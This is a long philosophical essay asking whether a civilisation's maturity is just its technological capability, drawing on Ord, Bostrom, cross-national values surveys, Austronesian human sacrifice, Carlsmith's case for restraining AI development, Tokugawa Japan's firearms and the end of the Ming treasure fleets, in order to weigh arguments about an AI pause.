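The philosopher Toby Ord developed the comparison in "The Precipice" (2020). A typical mammal species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old, so humanity is at roughly the stage of a sixteen-year-old who will live to eighty. Ord says that we can assess humanity as we would a person, by its civilisational virtues and vices. It is imprudent when it takes needless risks with its whole future, for example, and impatient when it favours the present generation's passing interests over everything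 that might come later. (Whether humanity is the kind of thing that can have virtues is a further question.)

Virtues come in degrees, but Ord also describes a threshold, which he calls existential security. A civilisation reaches it when the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. He puts the present risk at about one in six over the next hundred years. If it stayed at that level, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be

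(5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 16%.

Getting through one dangerous century is therefore not enough. Ord proposes that after reaching security, humanity should undertake a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they do anything irreversible on a grand scale. They would need to settle only enough ethical questions to be confident about each large step. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that ordinary social change is often irreversible too, so preventing irreversible change for long would require an extremely powerful world government. Ord could reply that he wants to postpone only the largest choices, but somebody would still have to decide which choices those were and stop anyone who went ahead with them.

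A more basic objection to wisdom in proportion to power as a standard of maturity is that it is too easy to meet. Hunter-gatherers can do little damage, so they need little wisdom to meet it, and a civilisation could restore the balance by forgetting how to make weapons. Sagan's image rules out the hunter-gatherers, because a society with so little power is still a child and hasn't yet faced the test. Ord rules out forgetting, because he wants humanity to fulfil its potential as well as survive. He thinks a permanent freeze on technology would probably be an existential catastrophe. This is not an objection to slowing one part of technology temporarily.

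People who apply Sagan's image of technological adolescence to AI draw different lessons from it. Amodei took the title of his January essay from the phrase. He argued in the essay that even a substantial slowdown was untenable, but in September he asked for slower progress. *The Ethics of Building What We Cannot Control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that other civilisations may have died in their own technological adolescence. If so, the burden of proof lies with those who assume that we will survive the arrival of superintelligence. By the post's standard, maturity means having the wisdom to make such a system safe, not the power to build it.

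### Self-regulation

Some astrobiologists define maturity without mentioning virtue at all. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, describe it in terms of feedback between a planet and what lives on it. They distinguish four stages:

- In an immature biosphere, like that of the early Earth, life has little influence on the air, oceans and rocks.
- In a mature biosphere, life and the planet shape each other strongly. Microbes filled the atmosphere with oxygen, for example, and some biological processes help to keep conditions stable.
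- In an immature technosphere, technology changes the whole planet without anyone having intended it. This is where we are now.
- In a mature technosphere, people deliberately adjust those effects so that both their civilisation and the biosphere can last.

To show how a civilisation gets stuck at the third stage, Frank and colleagues use a simple climate model. It compares the speed at which a growing population disturbs the climate with the disturbance that people can tolerate:

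γ = (*S* × *P* × *N*) / (*B* × Δ*T*).

*S* is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide causes, *P* is the carbon dioxide each person produces, and *N* is the largest population the planet can support. *B* is the birth rate without help from technology, and Δ*T* is the temperature change the civilisation can withstand. If γ is above 1, people push the climate past what they can bear within a few generations, faster than natural processes can correct it. In one run of the model, the population then falls by half within three centuries. A civilisation could lower its γ from 1.5 to 0.75 by halving emissions per person.

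The model covers only climate, but the general idea is that a mature system maintains the conditions it depends on, as a living cell does. Our civilisation has worldwide networks of trade and communication, but it damages the climate that supports them. In this respect, Frank and colleagues rank it below the biosphere of a planet with no technology. They conclude that energy use alone, the basis of the Kardashev scale, cannot describe how a civilisation develops. The treaty that saved the ozone layer and the search for dangerous asteroids are early signs of the fourth stage. Frank and colleagues suggest that AI might one day help people act on what they know about their effects on the planet. In their view, a benevolent dictator would not count as planetary intelligence, because the control would come from one place.

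In *Planetary Intelligence*, an otherwise friendly response, Lineweaver (2022) raises several objections. In biology, old age and death follow maturity, so he finds it strange to imagine a mature stage that lasts indefinitely. He doubts that anyone can rank very different forms of intelligence on one scale. He adds that if mature technospheres are common and last for billions of years, we should perhaps have seen one. He considers the theory a useful fiction, a myth that people may need in order to survive.

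The first objection is the weakest, because on Frank and colleagues' account Earth's biosphere has been mature for about 2.5 billion years without dying of old age. The lack of any sign of other civilisations is better evidence, but only against civilisations that spread or make themselves conspicuous. Frank and colleagues suggest that a sustainable civilisation might use less energy and be harder to see. A deeper problem is that stability is not always good. Even without a dictator, a worldwide society in which everyone helped to enforce an oppressive order could keep its climate steady for a million years.

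Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, explain why a civilisation might have to choose stability or collapse. They start from research on cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wealth, patents, crime and total energy use rise faster than population. If a quantity grows in proportion to *N*^β and β is 1.2, a city with twice as many people has about 2.3 times as much of it. Bettencourt and colleagues put this into an equation for population growth:

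d*N*/d*t* = (*Y*₀/*E*)*N*^β − (*R*/*E*)*N*.

Here *Y*₀ sets the scale of the city's resources, *R* is what it takes to maintain one person, and *E* is what it takes to add one. When β is greater than 1, a growing city's population grows faster than exponentially and, according to the equation, reaches infinity in a finite time. No real city can do that, so it must either collapse or make a major innovation that changes its way of life and restarts the process from a new position.

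Each restart delays the next crisis for less time than the one before. The interval until the next crisis is proportional to 1/*N*^(β−1), so with β at 1.2, it halves whenever the population becomes 32 times larger. Wong and Bartlett think that the internet is turning the world into something like a single city, which would follow the same law. Eventually, a crisis would arrive before people had found the innovation they needed to escape it, which Wong and Bartlett call burnout.

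They say that if β stays below 2, a civilisation could in theory continue for ever by meeting every deadline. Above 2, which they think might happen if most communication took place between artificial agents, the deadlines would get closer together and leave it a fixed lifespan. But this dividing line depends on how much the population grows between crises. If it doubles each time, the model is harsher than they suggest. Even with β at 1.2, each interval is about 13% shorter than the last, and an endless series of them adds up to less than eight times the first, so a civilisation that had 100 years before its first crisis would run out of time within about 773 years.

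A civilisation can avoid burnout by noticing where it is heading and giving up growth in favour of stability and well-being, which Wong and Bartlett call a homeostatic awakening. It must learn how to change course in time, and some civilisations would understand the danger too late. Wong and Bartlett see small precedents in the ban on chemicals that destroyed ozone, the moratorium on whaling, and the reduction of the world's nuclear arsenal from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000. Bhutan, whose government aims at "Gross National Happiness" instead of economic output, is a more doubtful example because, as they acknowledge, it was in little danger of burning out.

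The model would also explain why we see no aliens, since they would either have collapsed or lost interest in expanding. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) had already argued that exponential growth may be unsustainable, and that slower-growing civilisations would not have had time to reach us. But a galaxy with no other civilisations would look the same, and Wong and Bartlett admit that they have no direct evidence for their hypothesis. A reply, *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, argues that they underestimate the possibility that civilisations periodically reorganise and keep growing.

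Human population growth also fits the model badly. The world's population grew by about 2% a year in the late 1960s and now grows by less than 1%, even though the internet has connected far more people since then. One could restate the theory in terms of energy, but the population slowdown shows that growth can weaken without a crisis or a collective decision. Wong and Bartlett allow for this, and imagine that people might become so absorbed in social media and video games that civilisation stops expanding. Such a civilisation might last a very long time, but it would be strange to call it mature if it had stopped growing only because people were distracted.

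### How the accounts differ

Some of these accounts describe maturity as a threshold, and others as a direction of development. They also differ on whether a society with simple technology could be mature.

| Account | What it requires | Threshold or degree? | Possible with low capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | People think for themselves | Degree, for a whole public | Yes, if people can read and publish |
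| Toynbee | A society meets challenges of its own making | Degree | Yes, if it keeps developing |
| Schweitzer | People act for the good of all | Degree | Largely, though hardship counts against it |
| Gandhi | People do their duty and master their desires | Degree | Yes |
| Sagan | A civilisation survives the power to destroy itself | Threshold | No, because the test has not begun |
| Ord | Prudence, patience and lasting safety | Degree for virtues, threshold for safety | Not fully, because safety needs defences |
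| Frank and colleagues | People deliberately keep the planet stable | Threshold | No |
| Wong and Bartlett | A civilisation gives up growth before it burns out | Threshold | Perhaps |

Gandhi and Kant disagree most sharply over tradition. Gandhi admires India for remaining "immovable", and urges its people to hold on to their old civilisation as a child clings to its mother's breast. Kant uses almost the same image for immaturity when he describes people whose guardians keep them in leading-strings. Both men could approve if each generation of villagers examined the old ways and chose them again. But Kant would call the villagers immature, however virtuously they lived, if they kept the old plough only because their ancestors had decided to.

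Toynbee thought that Gandhi's campaign was defeating its own purpose. He observed that Indians revered Gandhi as a saint but followed him only where he led them towards a Western kind of parliamentary state, and that Indian industrialists were among his most effective supporters. Toynbee also used the term "arrested civilisations" for societies that perfect one way of life and then stop developing, and he counted the Polynesians and the Spartans among them. A society that had truly stood still for thousands of years might also fit that description.

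Writers also disagree about whether a mature civilisation would expand. Wong and Bartlett expect it to lose its ambition to spread through space, whereas Sagan and Ord hope a wise humanity would eventually go there. These views are not quite incompatible, because a civilisation might settle other planets slowly, without the runaway growth that leads to burnout. But people will disagree about which civilisations are mature if some think maturity requires expansion and others think it requires stopping.

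None of the accounts requires anything close to maximum productivity and control over nature. Frank and colleagues probably set the most demanding standard. They expect a mature technosphere to manage its climate and deflect asteroids, but mention altering the lives of stars only as a distant possibility. Ord wants humanity to achieve far more eventually, but he puts security and reflection first. In his view, a permanent halt could deprive a wise civilisation of most of its potential without making it less wise.

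## Does maturity come down to capability after all?

People who hold the capability view can admit that wisdom, security and decency matter to a civilisation. They can still argue that these things are themselves kinds of power, or that power brings them about. But such arguments tend to run together three different claims:

- The identity claim is that a civilisation's maturity is nothing over and above its capability.
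- The causal claim is that greater capability makes a civilisation more mature.
- The proxy claim is that capability is a reliable sign of maturity.

Height is a good proxy for maturity among children, because a twelve-year-old is usually both taller and more responsible than a four-year-old. But height and responsibility are different things, since taking growth hormone would not make a child more responsible.

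Only the identity claim amounts to the capability view. Someone who holds the broad view can accept the other two claims, and capability can cause maturity only if they are different things. The causal claim still matters to the debate about a pause. If only near-maximal power could make people wise and decent, a civilisation that stopped short of it would never mature, even on the broad view.

### Wisdom as a technology

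One way to defend the identity claim is to treat wisdom as a form of capability, and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) offers a way to do this. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, but could not put one back if it did.

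To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines a different history of nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and somebody would have used such a bomb. Even in his optimistic version, people abandon the cities and the authorities execute anyone caught with forbidden materials.

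Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. States currently cannot reliably stop small groups from doing great harm, and the world has no reliable way to solve global problems. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He thinks the world would need much greater capacities for preventive policing and global governance to become safe in general.

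A defender of the capability view can point to the word "capacities", and to Bostrom's use of "technology" in its broadest sense, which covers institutional designs, organisational techniques and ideologies as well as machines. In this sense, a constitution and a method of checking that countries keep a treaty are technologies, just as a steam engine is. The defender can then argue that a civilisation that destroys itself because its governments couldn't cooperate lacked a technology, and that a wise civilisation is simply a more capable one.

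Bostrom doesn't reach this conclusion. He widens "technology" to explain what could be a black ball, since a new ideology might wreck a civilisation as thoroughly as a new weapon. He says we have not drawn one because we have been lucky, not because we have been particularly careful or wise. He seems to think of wisdom as something people bring to their inventions.

The bigger problem is that the wider definition weakens the case against a pause. That case began with technological maturity, which covers only technical power. If capability also includes the ability to govern well and keep agreements, a civilisation could have nearly all possible technical power and still be far from fully capable. A pause might add to its capability, because governments that agreed to halt AI development and made the agreement hold would have learned to do something they cannot do now. They would lose some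 technical power and gain some power to coordinate, and we cannot tell from the argument which matters more.

Even the wider definition leaves something out, because having an ability is different from using it well. In the "Nicomachean Ethics", Aristotle distinguishes cleverness, which is skill at reaching whatever goal one has, from practical wisdom, which also requires good goals. A world government with excellent policing could stop terrorists, but it could also crush all dissent. Bostrom warns that a surveillance system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" even if its builders never intend to use it that way. He suggests designing it so that several independent parties must consent before it operates. This would help, but the parties in two civilisations with the same safeguards could still be willing to consent to different things.

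The defender could count good motives as a capability too. But "capability" would then mean whatever makes a civilisation mature, so the claim that maturity is capability would be true by definition and uninformative.

### Power and survival

The physicist David Deutsch makes a bolder case for power in "The Beginning of Infinity" (2011). He argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow, provided they know how. Any evil that physics doesn't make inevitable therefore persists only because nobody knows how to remove it. Deutsch calls this the principle of optimism. When plague killed Europeans in 1348, for example, antibiotics were physically possible, but nobody knew how to make them. He defines wealth as the range of physical transformations that people can bring about, which is very close to capability. Since nobody can foresee every danger, he thinks the best protection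 is to keep increasing knowledge and wealth.

A defender of the capability view could add that a civilisation vulnerable to the next plague or asteroid is like a small child, who survives only if nothing goes badly wrong. They would be right that survival requires capability. In roughly a billion years, the Sun will be bright enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, and good judgement will not save a civilisation that cannot leave or shield the planet.

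But Deutsch's principle doesn't imply that more knowledge always means less evil. A person who knows how to start a car but not how to brake is missing some knowledge, and would be safer with even less. So the order in which people learn things matters. In Bostrom's story, people learn to make bombs from batteries before they learn to defend a city against such bombs.

Deutsch's admirers can reply that the defence will come. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests, for example, that very good vaccines, protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system might protect against an engineered disease as well as mass surveillance would. A commenter objected that the post exaggerated what Bostrom recommends, and that he would agree that there are various countermeasures. But a defence has to arrive in time, and for some threats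 there may be none. Bostrom suggests that nothing may ever protect people against nuclear weapons. If so, a world where anyone could make them would remain permanently vulnerable.

Power also creates most of the danger it is supposed to protect us from. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, and the part from natural causes at only about one in 10,000. If he is even roughly right, a civilisation that learned to stop every asteroid and supervolcano would have removed less than a thousandth of its risk.

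Deutsch also replies that knowledge includes moral knowledge. He thinks people improve their moral ideas by criticising them, much as scientists improve theories. On this account, a rich country that keeps slaves lacks knowledge, just as a country without antibiotics does. This makes his principle more plausible but much less useful to the capability view, since knowing that slavery is wrong gives nobody more control over nature. Some slaveholders, such as Thomas Jefferson, knew that slavery was wrong and kept slaves anyway, so their failing doesn't seem to have been a lack of knowledge.

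### Do richer countries have better values?

Perhaps wealth and technology will bring wisdom and decency, so a civilisation doesn't need to pursue them separately. Researchers can at least partly test this causal claim by comparing countries.

In *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), Inglehart and Welzel used the World Values Survey, which asks people in most of the world's countries about their beliefs, to score each country on what they call self-expression values. These include trust, tolerance, political activism, support for gender equality and an emphasis on free speech. They then correlated the scores with other measures. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.

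| Correlation of self-expression values with | All available countries | High-income countries only |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 0.81 (86 countries) | 0.43 (29) |
| Lawful, uncorrupt government | 0.82 (91) | 0.64 (29) |
| Women's economic and political power | 0.75 (68) | 0.68 (28) |
| Effective democracy | 0.85 (90) | 0.81 (29) |

To see what these correlations mean, imagine picking two countries at random. If income and values both follow a bell curve, the chance that the richer country also has the higher values score is

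1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation. This comes to 80% for all countries and 64% for rich ones, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Some of the drop is to be expected, because rich countries differ less from each other in income. But it does mean that once a country is rich, its exact income reveals much less about its people's values.

Inglehart and Welzel think security is the main reason for the link. People who grow up taking survival for granted can give priority to freedom and self-expression. Modern jobs also require people to use their own judgement, which makes them harder to order about. When the Cold War ended, countries tended to move further towards democracy if these values were already stronger than their earlier level of democracy would predict. This difference accounted for about half of the variation in how far countries moved.

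These findings fit the causal claim, but Inglehart and Welzel say they are not trying to demonstrate causes in the paper. They also list ways the process can fail. Industrialisation can lead to fascism, communism or theocracy as well as democracy. Fast growth can make an authoritarian government more popular. Economic collapse can undo earlier changes, as it did in Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain during the Great Depression. They report that the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, using different data, found that neither wealth nor democracy produced the other. Both seemed to reflect each country's long history. For instance, a country that has had fair courts for centuries might become rich and democratic because of them.

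Ruck, Bentley and Lawson (2020), in *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development*, tested whether changes in values came before or after development. They had survey answers from 476,583 people in 109 countries, but none from before 1990. To estimate values back to 1900, they assumed that people form their values when young and mostly keep them, and used the answers of people born in each decade to estimate the values of that period. They found that a rise in what they call secular-rationality (less religion, more political engagement and more respect for individual rights) tended to come before a rise in income and secondary schooling. A rise in cosmopolitanism (mainly trust in outsiders and in people who break social norms) tended to come before a rise in democracy. Income did not predict later changes in either set of values.

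If this is right, the causal claim is backwards, at least for income. Ruck and colleagues point out that a change that consistently comes later can't be the cause, though coming first doesn't prove that something is one. The result depends, however, on older people's present opinions still reflecting their youth. An 85-year-old Spaniard who grew up under Franco may think very differently now. One part of the result also favours the capability view, since longer life expectancy came before increases in both schooling and democracy, and people live longer partly because of medicine and clean water.

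*Cultures and Persons*, a review of cross-cultural research, describes a third result. In an analysis of 49 countries, Welzel found that growing wealth predicted a shift in values and that a shift in values also predicted growing wealth. All three studies draw on much the same surveys, so their disagreement probably comes from their methods. The correlation between wealth and these values is well established, but the direction of influence is still unsettled.

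It is also unclear whether the values of poorer countries will follow those of rich ones as they develop. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that they had moved further apart on 27 of 40 values. The share of Australians who considered obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% in their first survey to 18% in their latest, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32% to 49%. Inglehart and Welzel could answer that most Pakistanis have yet to reach the level of security at which values change. That would fit the paper's finding that countries with similar incomes held similar values throughout the period.

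None of this shows that richer countries have better values in every respect. In Ruck and colleagues' data, people with secular-rational values tended to be less public-spirited. For example, they were more likely to say that they paid taxes only because they had to. And many Pakistani parents would deny that Australians have improved by caring less about obedience.

### Human sacrifice in the Pacific

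Surveys cover only the recent past, when every country already had a modern state. Evidence from older societies gives the causal claim less support. In *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016), Joseph Watts and colleagues studied 93 Austronesian cultures, whose languages descend from one spoken in Taiwan. Their ancestors settled islands from Madagascar to Easter Island, and some lived in small kin groups while others built kingdoms. According to the Max Planck Society's summary, *The dark side of religion*, priests and chiefs usually ordered the sacrifices, and the victims were typically slaves or others of low status. The occasion might be a chief's funeral, a new boat or a broken taboo.

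| Degree of social stratification | Cultures | Practised human sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Moderate | 46 | 17 (37%) |
| High | 27 | 18 (67%) |

A simple count like this can mislead. If ten island cultures inherited sacrifice from one ancestral people, they don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Gray and Watts (2017), in *Cultural macroevolution matters*, explain how biologists' methods deal with it. The researchers used a family tree of the languages to approximate how the peoples were related. They then used a computer model to estimate where on the tree each custom had appeared or disappeared, and whether having one custom changed the chance of gaining or losing the other.

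In the model, cultures with human sacrifice seemed less likely to lose an existing social hierarchy and more likely to develop rigid classes. The researchers concluded that rulers used sacrifice to frighten people into obedience. If so, cruelty helped some societies become and remain stratified, and was not just left over from a simpler way of life.

Quartz's *Was a modern, unjust society built on the bones of human sacrifice?* reports that the anthropologist Joseph Henrich was sceptical of using the evolution of languages in this way and warned against inferring a cause. The worry is that people can copy a ritual from their neighbours without copying their language, so the ritual's history may not follow the language tree. Gray and Watts reply that simulations with realistic amounts of borrowing still recover the right language tree, and that archaeological and genetic evidence supports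 the Austronesian one. This shows that the tree is probably accurate, but it doesn't show that sacrifice was inherited along with language.

The finding is also only indirect evidence about capability, because stratification here means inherited differences in wealth and status, and a society can become more unequal without becoming more powerful. Gray and Watts do not claim that sacrifice would have the same effect in a modern state, which has other ways of preserving inequality. But large, organised societies in the Pacific did tend to be stratified, so the study makes it hard to believe that every step towards greater power brings greater decency. If growing power does eventually make societies more humane, some may have to get worse first. Basava's study of killing in war also found no clear link between complexity and restraint.

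### Moral progress as a luxury

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell propose a theory that could explain both the Pacific evidence and the surveys. They compare human hostility to outsiders to the armour of water fleas. Some species of water flea grow spines and helmets only if they detect traces of predators in the water where they develop, because armour slows them down. Similarly, people who grow up among signs of danger from other groups, such as infectious disease or fighting over scarce food, tend to reserve their moral concern for their own side. People who grow up in safety can more easily extend it to foreigners or animals. On this theory, inclusive morality is a luxury good, in the sense that it is likely to become common and last only where conditions are very favourable.

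They cite several kinds of evidence. Widespread opposition to slavery and concern for animals came after productivity began to rise quickly in Britain and western Europe in the mid-eighteenth century. Racism and xenophobia increase in severe economic downturns, and hostility between groups increases when a state fails. In experiments by Henrich and others, one person divided a sum of money with a stranger, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. People from societies with developed markets divided the money much more fairly than people from societies without them.

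Most of this evidence is correlational, and Buchanan and Powell claim only that safety and prosperity are necessary for inclusive morality, since good conditions "do not ensure it". People still have to campaign for the change. British abolitionists arranged speaking tours by people who had escaped slavery, and sent artists on to slave ships under false pretences to draw what they saw. They also needed cheap printing, a public that could read, freedom of expression and a government that responded to opinion. Even in good conditions, old attitudes can persist for generations. Buchanan and Powell give the example of the American South, where herders who could not rely on the police developed a culture of violent honour that outlasted the conditions that produced it.

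The history of slavery seems to support the causal claim less well if we start earlier. By the time Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, British ships had taken more than three million Africans from their homes. Better ships, more capital and richer customers for sugar had helped the trade to grow. Buchanan and Powell treat the animal welfare movement as a striking case of moral progress, but the prosperity that helped the movement also lets people eat far more meat, and Bostrom notes that modern factory farming mistreats large numbers of animals. In both cases, new capabilities made a wrong much larger before or while prosperity helped people to oppose it.

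Moral gains can also disappear without any loss of technical skill. By 1933, German scientists had won more Nobel Prizes than those of any other country. The Nazis then used a modern school system to make children less humane. Buchanan and Powell describe a manual that told teachers to instil the Golden Rule in their pupils but make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". On their theory, believing they are in danger is enough to narrow people's morality, even if the danger isn't real, and politicians can use newspapers and schools to persuade them of it.

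The Nazi case suggests that a sense of security, which is different from power, helps people become more inclusive. Inglehart and Welzel also emphasise security. Power can provide security, but two countries with the same average income could give their people very different amounts of it if one spent its money on health care and pensions and the other on missiles and palaces.

A weak version of the causal claim therefore seems right. Some capability is probably necessary for widespread tolerance, because people who are hungry or afraid find it hard to care about strangers. But most people in rich countries already have enough food and physical safety, so this doesn't suggest that a civilisation needs near-maximal power. The surveys don't show that either, because the richest country in Inglehart and Welzel's sample had an income of about $65,000 per person. At 2% growth a year, that would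 exceed $470,000 in a century, and nobody knows what values people would have then.

### A neutral standard?

A defender of the capability view may say that the real reason to define maturity by power is that it lets people compare civilisations without assuming the answer to a moral question. A monk and a merchant who disagree about whether prayer or trade makes a society great can still agree about how many ships its harbour holds. On this view, anyone who adds justice or wisdom to the definition must first decide what is just or wise, and will probably decide that their own civilisation has the most of it.

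But the merchant and the monk agree only on the number of ships, and the monk has no reason to accept that ships make a society mature. Choosing capability as the standard is already a judgement about what matters in a civilisation. The British philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar complaint in "Principia Ethica" (1903) about Herbert Spencer, who tended to write as if more evolved conduct were better because it was more evolved. Moore argued that however exactly we describe a thing, whether it is good remains an open question. In the same way, someone can know everything about a civilisation's power and still sensibly ask whether the civilisation is mature.

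Moore's argument is not conclusive. People once knew that a cup held water and could sensibly ask whether it held H₂O, yet water is H₂O. But chemists had evidence for that identity, because they could split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and its composition helped to explain how it behaved. Similar support for the claim that maturity is power would have to show that power explains what else people mean when they call a civilisation mature, including how it uses its power. Bostrom's rich world of unconscious machines makes that look unlikely.

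Comparisons of capability also involve value judgements. Suppose one country can cure malaria but cannot build a nuclear weapon, and another can build the weapon but not cure the disease. To say which is more capable, you have to decide how much each ability counts. Morris gave war-making as many points as information technology, but a pacifist might have given it none.

Moral attitudes and conduct are easier to study than the argument implies. Inglehart and Welzel found a correlation of 0.94 between the national results of two organisations that surveyed life satisfaction in the same 97 countries. Watts and colleagues could record which cultures practised human sacrifice without first proving that it was wrong. Researchers can count sacrifices as well as ships, and in both cases somebody has to decide what the count shows about maturity.

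A defender might accept all this and use "mature" to mean only "powerful", without implying that maturity is good. The claim that maturity is the same as capability would then be true, but it would no longer support the case against a pause. Saying that a pause would stop humanity from becoming mature would mean only that it would stop humanity from becoming as powerful as possible. Many supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence would agree, since they want the ban in order to limit that power.

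### Capability as a sign of maturity

The evidence supports the proxy claim better than the identity claim, but only within limits. Someone who thought tolerance and honest government were part of maturity, and knew only the incomes of two modern countries, could sensibly guess that the richer one was more mature. The guess would be much less reliable if both were already rich. Similarly, height is a good guide to maturity among children but almost no guide among adults. Among the Austronesian cultures, a guess based on how stratified a society was would often have been wrong.

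A proxy can also fail once people aim at it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when governments rely on it to control something. A government that wanted to look mature could raise the country's income by making people work longer hours or by closing independent courts that delayed construction. Neither would improve the qualities that income usually indicates.

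An AI pause raises a different difficulty, because the loss of capability would be deliberate. A civilisation usually has less power than its neighbours because it is poorer, less organised or less secure. If it has less because its people decided not to build something, its lower capability is no longer evidence of those weaknesses, just as weight loss is not a sign of illness in someone who is fasting. To judge its maturity, one would have to look at how they made the decision and whether it was a good one.

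## Is giving up a technology a sign of maturity?

People who favour a pause sometimes describe choosing not to develop or use a technology that one could have as a sign of a mature civilisation. Their critics see that choice as timidity or the start of decline. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, comes close to the first view in an essay of March 2026. He thinks "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably restrain AI a good deal, especially as it approached systems that could transform the world. But he also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake. He wants developers to show that each new stage is safe before they begin it.

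Like Bostrom, he weighs the safety gained by waiting against the yearly risks of waiting. He concludes that another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects safety research to achieve that yearly reduction for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

Wisdom and coordination are different things, however, and a wise country might still race. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too. If the rival waits, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk. To see when waiting is better, suppose the country values extinction at 0, a world that it leads at 100, a world that its rival leads at *x*, and a world that neither leads at the midpoint between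 100 and *x*. If the rival waits, the country should wait too when

0.9 × (100 + *x*)/2 > 0.5 × 100,

or when *x* is above about 11. Even a government that thought its rival's world only an eighth as good as its own should therefore wait, provided it trusted the rival to do the same. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and who each settle for a hare if they expect the others to wander off. A civilisation could fail to hold back because its members distrust one another, even if none of them is reckless. But both governments must believe something like these numbers. As Carlsmith says, a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary may rush whatever anyone else does.

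Carlsmith also lists ways restraint could do harm, and he worries most that it could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve a product without controlling it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build any. Rival countries have no neutral body to do the same job. If American developers had to prove to international inspectors that a new model was safe, they might have to reveal how it worked, and they would expect the secrets to reach China. Governments could avoid this by merging their projects into one, or a single country could become strong enough to impose limits on everyone else. In both cases, very few people would control an extremely powerful technology. Like Barnett, Carlsmith fears the surveillance needed to police research on algorithms. He adds that democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states.

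### Guns in Japan

The best-known story of a people giving up a powerful technology comes from "Giving Up the Gun" (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English. As Watt (1979) summarises it in *A Giant Step Back*, Portuguese sailors brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and about fifty years later the Japanese could land 40,000 gunners in Korea. From 1603, Perrin says, they began to give guns up. The samurai had spent their lives mastering the sword and resented peasants who could kill them after a little training, so the government took over gunmaking and allowed very little of it. Guns fell out of use and returned only after 1853, when an American fleet under Commodore Perry arrived and Japan's rulers found they could not defend the country.

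Kirkus Reviews took the story as proof of "Japanese sagacity". Perrin concluded from it that people can control technology, and even that a prosperous and civilised life doesn't need economic growth. Watt doubted both conclusions because Japan was a closed feudal society enjoying a long peace.

Historians of Japan reject most of the story. Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun* that peasants kept guns to protect their crops and often owned more of them than the warriors did. In 1687, peasants in the Matsumoto domain had over 1,000 guns, while warriors had 200. Weapons laws dealt mainly with who could carry swords, and their chief purpose was to distinguish warriors from everyone else. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the period. But the shogunate did restrict the making of new guns, and gunsmiths hardly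 improved them. From 1643 the Japanese knew of flintlocks, which were better than their matchlocks, but they never adopted them widely.

The Japanese kept their guns, mostly stopped shooting each other and largely stopped developing better weapons. This history is closer to an AI pause than Perrin's version is, because people went on using the tools they had. It is also a better example of restraint, because villagers had guns they could have fired. Enomoto describes an informal agreement under which lords did not fire on protesting villagers, and villagers brought guns to protests only to give signals.

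More than two centuries with very little war was a great achievement, but fear also helped to keep the peace. An ordinance of 1610 threatened everyone in a village with death if the village used weapons in a dispute over land or water. The shogunate controlled gunmaking partly to protect its own position, since it wanted to prevent hostile lords from rearming. Carlsmith has a similar worry about a country that restrains everyone else's AI.

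### The last Ming fleets

Critics of restraint often point to China. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven enormous state fleets across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa, and then the voyages stopped. In the popular version, a timid court abandoned the sea to the Europeans.

Zheng He's voyages ended gradually. According to EBSCO, the Hongxi emperor halted them during his short reign in 1424–25, and his successor allowed one more expedition. Independent Chinese PEN Center's *China at sea* dates a ban on building deep-sea ships to 1436. Macmillan's *Zheng He’s Voyages* says that after 1474 the government broke up its remaining large ships for timber. The main reason was money. Officials complained that the voyages cost a great deal and brought back little, and the officials were also competing with the emperors for control of revenue. Private merchants kept trading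 overseas.

The voyages also did harm. The China Project's *The last voyage of famed Chinese admiral Zheng He* reports the historian Geoff Wade's argument that the fleets carried cannon and tens of thousands of soldiers to project Chinese power. Zheng He deposed rulers in Java, Sumatra and Sri Lanka. Ending the voyages probably spared other places the same treatment, but there is little sign that officials acted for the sake of foreigners. They were cancelling an expense, which is different from holding back from something they were tempted to do.

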